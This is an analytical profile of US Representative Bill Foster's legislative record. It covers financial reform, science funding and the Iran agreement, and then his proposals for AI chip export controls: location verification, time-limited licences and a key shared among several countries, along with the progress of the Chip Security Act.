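Sources disagree about whether Foster sits on the Science Committee in 2025–26. Ballotpedia's *Bill Foster (Illinois)* lists him as a member for 2021–22 and 2025–26, but not for 2023–24. But in April 2026 the *Full Biography* from his congressional office still said that he "previously served" there. The same page describes the coronavirus panel in the present tense, although his appointments to it date from 2020 and 2021. The office probably wrote the text in 2023 or 2024 and never updated it, so Ballotpedia is more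 likely to be right.

An older version of the biography from Bill Foster's congressional office, dated December 2018, lists him on Financial Services in each of his first five Congresses and on the Science Committee in the fifth. His campaign says he was appointed to the Science Committee in his fourth, which is consistent with his part in a 2015 hearing on gene editing.

### Financial reform

Foster reached Congress during the financial crisis, and the first major legislation he worked on was the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The act tightened supervision of large banks, regulated much of the derivatives trade and created a federal bureau to protect consumers of financial products. According to his campaign, the House included all ten of his amendments in its version of the bill, and "6.5 of these survived the compromise with the Senate". That figure is more convincing than the ten amendments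 some accounts credit him with in the final law, because his own campaign would have no reason to understate the number.

Ten successful amendments would be a good record for a member in his first full term, but the campaign does not describe them or connect them with physics. His experience running a business may have been as useful as his physics background.

His technical background is more obviously relevant to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in tiny fractions of a second. The campaign says that his knowledge of business, finance and high-speed electronics makes him "uniquely qualified" to deal with it. Having worked on fast chips at Fermilab, he could certainly follow an argument about how quickly a trading system responds, but the campaign cites no law or regulation that resulted from his expertise. When he returned to the committee in 2013, his party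 was in the minority, and he spent much of his effort defending Dodd–Frank against Republican attempts to weaken it.

### Science budgets and gene editing

Congress normally decides how much to spend on science one year at a time. Foster argues that many members think of research as being like road construction, which the government can stop and restart when it likes. But if a research group loses its funding for a year, its specialists find other jobs and its equipment may go out of use, so a single bad budget can destroy a project that took decades to build. Foster had some experience of this, having helped plan electronics for the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider.

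In an interview with Scientific American (Vergano, 2026), Foster proposed funding US research on a budget cycle of at least two years, because experiments now often take much longer than that. He accused the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body of Donald Trump's second administration, of taking "a wrecking ball" to programmes it did not understand. He also ranked the administration's hostility to immigrants among the greatest long-term threats to American science, because so many of the country's scientific achievements have come from people born elsewhere.

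Foster has had limited power over any of this because the appropriations committees write the annual spending bills, and he has sat on other committees. He has relied mainly on persuasion, co-chairing the House's informal groups for research and for the national laboratories and taking other members to visit the laboratories. Congress has not adopted his proposed two-year cycle.

He had a more definite success with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique developed in 2012. Foster thought it might cure inherited illnesses such as sickle-cell anaemia but could also disrupt society, and he urged the Science Committee to examine it. The committee held a hearing, and he says people told him it was among the best attended in the committee's history. The campaign says he "led" hearings on human genetic engineering, but Republicans chaired the committee at the time, so his own wording, that it took place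 "at my urging", is more accurate.

### The Iran agreement

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. A country can make a nuclear weapon from either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the agreement dealt with both. Iran had to restrict its uranium enrichment, rebuild a reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium, and admit international inspectors. Congress had to decide whether to try to block the deal, and much of the argument was about whether Iran could cheat without being caught.

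Foster, the only physicist in Congress, had more than a dozen classified briefings on the nuclear agreement with Iran, many of them one-to-one sessions with technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury. He says members of both parties routinely asked him about parts of the agreement. He announced his support for it at a press conference with Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, and Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb. He later wrote that his support rested on "verification and science, not trust of the Iranian regime".

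Foster's training as a physicist let him question specialists in detail about Iran's plutonium production and judge their answers. His campaign goes too far in saying that it made him "uniquely capable" of evaluating that production. He had spent his career on particle detectors and accelerators, and he relied on specialists for much of his information.

Foster's influence on the result is hard to find. No Republican voted for the Iran nuclear agreement when the House rejected it in September 2015, including those who had consulted him. The agreement took effect because its opponents could not get a resolution against it through the Senate, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Physics could help establish how likely inspectors were to detect a violation, but many opponents objected to other things, such as the money Iran would gain from the end of sanctions.

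### Where science stops

Foster made a similar distinction, telling Vergano that people should think separately about "issues that are pure science" and those that are really human choices. He counts climate change and the medical benefits of vaccines as pure science, and says voters should not elect people who deny them.

His example of a human choice is the reopening of schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reopening could spread the virus to people who might die of it, most of them elderly, but keeping schools closed was badly harming children's mental health. Researchers could try to measure each harm, but no measurement could determine how much of one was worth accepting to reduce the other, and reasonable people could weigh them differently. He said that scientists who claim special insight into such decisions risk "overstepping our bounds".

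In the same interview he called for more research on "rational risk". He argued that people react strongly to a single horrific event and seldom ask whether the money needed to prevent another would do more good elsewhere. This is only partly consistent with his view of the school closures. Statistics can show how many deaths a given sum would prevent in two different programmes, but they are less help when the programmes prevent different kinds of harm, as the school policies did.

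Although Foster accepted the science of climate change, he voted against the American Clean Energy and Security Act in June 2009, as did 43 other Democrats. The bill would have set a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them, a system known as cap and trade. It narrowly passed the House but never became law.

Foster may have opposed the bill because of its costs or design, or because he worried about how supporting it would look in a district that had elected Hastert for twenty years. He is unlikely to have opposed it because he doubted climate science. Electoral caution cannot fully explain his votes in those years, because he also voted for the economic stimulus, the Affordable Care Act and Dodd–Frank, all of which Republicans campaigned against in 2010. In the safer 11th district, he has voted with his party more consistently, and in the 2021–2023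 Congress he supported President Biden's stated position every time.

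## Technology policy and AI chips, 2019–2026

Foster's work on AI in Congress began in 2019, when the Financial Services Committee set up a task force on AI and made him its chair. Over the next four years it held hearings on subjects such as cloud computing, automated trading, bias in lending algorithms and online identity. The task force could not send bills to the House, so its members had to pursue their ideas elsewhere.

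In February 2024 House leaders appointed Foster to a second panel, the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with 12 members from each party. Its December report made 89 recommendations on behalf of all 24 members, so Foster's own contribution is hard to identify.

In November 2025, Foster returned to financial policy and asked regulators to study the financial risk of a fall in the value of AI assets. A fall in share prices hurts shareholders first, but it endangers the whole financial system if banks and other lenders have financed companies that can repay them only if AI stays profitable.

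### Digital identity

In September 2020, a year after his task force held a hearing on identity, Foster introduced the Improving Digital Identity Act with members of both parties. The bill would have brought federal and state agencies together to plan a secure way for people to prove who they are online, and helped states upgrade their driving-licence systems. Congress did not pass it, and Foster introduced it again in 2021.

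In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Foster put digital identity first among the things Congress could do about AI. He said it would reduce many abuses of AI, because so much fraud depends on impersonation. He thought the huge amount of identity fraud during the COVID-19 years had made legislation politically easier, and he gave a bill a 50 per cent chance of passing in the Congress that ends in January 2027.

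A digital ID typically relies on a secret number, or key, stored in a person's phone. A government agency checks the person's documents and certifies that the key belongs to them. To verify a loan applicant's identity, a bank sends the phone a random number. The phone uses the key to digitally sign the number, and the bank can check the signature without learning the key. A fraudster can use AI to imitate a voice or a face but cannot produce the signature. The system does not protect people who are tricked into approving a fraudulent request.

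Foster wants to use much the same exchange to find out where AI chips are.

### Location verification

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got some through. Foster thinks this matters because computing power will limit what a country can do with AI even if everyone has the same software. If every country had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks, each could run only as many copies as its chips allowed. He told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), that AGI "is as immediate as nuclear technology".

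Inspectors cannot easily keep track of exported chips. In his talk, Foster described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had inspected and approved. He said the building was empty when Nvidia's inspectors returned a week or two later.

His alternative is location verification, a check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. It has four steps:

1. The data centre connects a trusted device, whose position is known, to its internal network.
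2. The device sends a random challenge to one GPU, the type of processor used in large numbers to train and run AI models.
3. The GPU signs the challenge with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends the answer back.
4. The device checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which GPU replied, and the reply time puts an upper limit on its distance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, or 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds. The signal has to travel both ways, so a GPU that replies within 10 microseconds is at most 1.5 kilometres away, which is Foster's "one mile". Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit over a fibre link is about 1 kilometre.

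| Time for the reply | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 100 microseconds | 15 km | 10 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

Any delay in the network or the chip makes the GPU seem farther away than it is. A nearby chip on a slow network may therefore fail the test, but a distant chip cannot pass it by replying slowly.

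Ten microseconds is hard to achieve because an ordinary processor needs roughly 20 microseconds to produce a common type of digital signature, and the small security processors inside chips are often slower. Engineers could use a faster kind of cryptographic reply or allow more time. A limit of 30 microseconds would still place the GPU within 4.5 kilometres, which is more than accurate enough to show that it has not been moved to China.

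The trusted device need not be expensive. Foster suggested an iPhone, locked so that nobody could alter its software and connected to the data centre's network by fibre. Satellites would confirm the phone's position, and the phone would contact the GPUs one at a time to confirm that they were present. At 10 microseconds each, contacting 100,000 GPUs would take one second, plus the time the phone needed to prepare and check the messages.

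A cheaper version would use a server elsewhere in the region. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this would give only a country-level location. That may be enough, because a reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would rule out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Fist said the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, did not know which exported chips to investigate. Location checks would let it separate the chips that were probably safe from those that deserved a visit.

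The method resembles the one Foster used as a student, when he used the arrival times of light in the Ohio water detector to work out where an event had begun. He did not mention the detector in his talk, and timing signals to measure distance is a common technique, so any direct influence is only an inference. His experience designing chips is more clearly connected to the proposal. He said he had spent more time than he should have reading Nvidia's manuals to see whether the idea would work.

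Location verification is reliable only if the key stays secret, the trusted device is where the checker thinks it is, and the software on both sides is sound. It also cannot find a chip that has stopped answering. The authorities would know something was wrong, but whoever had the chip could keep using it.

### Time-limited licences

Foster's second mechanism, time-limited licensing, is meant to make a stolen chip useless. A chip must renew its licence periodically to keep working. When the chip starts up, it checks for a valid licence and compares the expiry date with a trusted clock. If the licence has expired, the chip does not start.

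The clock could be on the internet, but Foster said that Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a secure timer. This would allow what he calls offline licensing, in which an operator renews a licence every six months and the chip needs no outside connection in between. A thief who stole a chip at a random moment could then use it for about three months on average, and six at most. Monthly licences would reduce the average to about two weeks, but a failure at the licensing office would shut down honest data centres much sooner.

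The scheme works only if nobody can start the chip without the check or reinstall older software that lacks it. Nvidia has worked on this problem for confidential computing, a service that keeps customers' data secret even from the owner of the machine. Foster said he was unsure from Nvidia's public documents whether the protection was complete, and he called this a delicate issue that he had not fully resolved.

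Licences would also give governments a regular opportunity to enforce other rules. Foster expects that owners of large numbers of chips will have to report how they use them. If Elon Musk stopped reporting, Foster said, the authorities could raise the matter when Musk's licence came up for renewal.

### A key shared by six countries

Foster does not want any US president to control the licences alone, because whoever issues them would have great power over AI. He said that the scientists he knows who have worked abroad now distrust the US government more than he would ever have believed. He also pointed out that the United States cannot make advanced chips by itself. Six or eight countries control essential steps, including the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the circuits, and Japan, which supplies chemicals.

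His solution is to split the cryptographic key that signs the licences. Each of six countries would hold a share, and any four could issue a licence together. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes four points to fix a cubic curve, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³. The designers choose a curve whose height at x = 0 is the secret key and give each country one other point on it. Any four countries can work out the curve and read off the key, but three cannot, because for every possible key there is a cubic that passes through their three points.

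Any four of the six countries could issue a licence, which allows 15 combinations, and it would take three to block one. The system would still work if two countries dropped out. Foster gave Taiwan as an example of a government that might not survive a war.

In the simplest version, the four countries assemble the key each time they use it, so somebody could copy it. Newer methods let them sign jointly without assembling it. A harder problem is that a chip accepts licences signed with whichever key its software specifies, and Nvidia, an American company, writes that software. The countries can divide the power to sign licences mathematically, but those other than the United States would still need some assurance that Washington would not order Nvidia to change the key.

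Foster called the shared key his "long game" because he believes it would lead to AI safety conferences "that mean something". Governments can make promises at such meetings but have had little means of enforcing them. If they jointly controlled the licences, they would have to agree on the conditions for running many GPUs, and an operator who broke those conditions would lose the use of the chips.

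The argument is sound for chips built to require the licences, but they would not affect chips already in use or those that China makes for itself. The United States would also have to give up sole control over a technology that both parties regard as vital to national security, which makes this the least likely part of Foster's plan.

### From Foster's plan to the Chip Security Act

In early May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he would soon introduce a bill giving the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting.

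The bill that reached the House on 15 May was narrower. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it, according to Reuters's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* names Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as the sponsor of the Senate version, and lists the Republican Bill Huizenga and Foster among those behind the House bill. Foster, formally a cosponsor, said that he and Cotton "agree on approximately nothing" else.

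The Chip Security Act required location verification but only a study of further measures such as time-limited licences. Companies would have to record where their chips were and report any that turned up in the wrong place. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely. Dropping the licences probably made it easier to attract Republicans and harder for the industry to object. Foster said it was "like pushing on an open door" to win agreement on the first part, knowing when smuggling has happened.

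In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. Its central requirement gives the Commerce Department up to a year to make exporters adopt a "chip security mechanism" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Location verification is now one of about four methods the department could choose, along with periodic inspections.

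| | Tracking | Licences | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan, early May 2025 | Required | Required | Six months |
| Bill introduced in May 2025 | Location verification required | Study only | Six months |
| Committee version, March 2026 | One of several methods | Not required | One year |

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Foster's story about Singapore supports her objection, since the data centre there had passed an inspection shortly before it was emptied. The committee's version could still produce a strong system if the Commerce Department chose location verification, but it no longer guarantees one. The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of support for Foster's proposal than it appears.

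### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had previously said it could not track its products after selling them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

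Supporters of the bill answered that much of the technology already existed. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks the AI chips in its data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that developers have working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before Congress required it, but the Action Fund replied that nobody could prove this without deploying the technology first.

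Both sides have a point. The physics is simple, and the prototypes show that a GPU can do its part. But they were tested on only a few machines with cooperative operators, while a full system would have to work in thousands of data centres, some of them run by people who want it to fail.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can show which country they are in. The company would not tell Reuters whether it could be used against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that the smuggled chips were "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, without saying whether they could be tracked.

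Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview, which the magazine published on 12 November. Foster said that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster had not asked the company why it was not already using such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

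Foster has an interest in the bill, and he is the only source for his account, but Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a wider compliance programme that Nvidia announced on 30 November. Companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia GPUs will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show where each GPU is, and government audits will use the records. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The programme makes it hard for the industry to argue that tracking by country is infeasible, at least when the customer cooperates.

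### The worry about back doors

Nvidia also objects on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors, which are hidden means of access, would give hackers and hostile governments a way into the chips. Customers abroad may also avoid a chip they think Washington can control. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about back doors, and that the company firmly denies having any.

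This objection is weak against location verification. A GPU that signs a challenge reveals its identity and rough position, but the exchange need not give anyone access to the chip's data or the power to turn it off. The draft bill that CSIS described also directed the Commerce Department to ensure that any mechanism it required did not create new vulnerabilities.

Time-limited licences are more exposed to the criticism. No one can use them to switch off a chip immediately, but a government can eventually stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, which is the purpose of the scheme. An attacker who disrupted the licensing system for long enough could also stop many chips. Long licences and a shared key would reduce this danger but not remove it.

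### The defence bill

By July 2026, supporters in Congress were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a bill on its own. China condemned the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

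Huang resigned in November after reports about his relationship with a woman who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of advanced GPUs to China. Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and in early December he appeared before House and Senate committees. He acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

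On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the bill apparently still allowed a choice of methods. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it.

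In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass was as high as 65 per cent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

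Foster is planning a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could not connect until the system had verified the licence. This would restore the half of his original plan that the Chip Security Act had reduced to a study.
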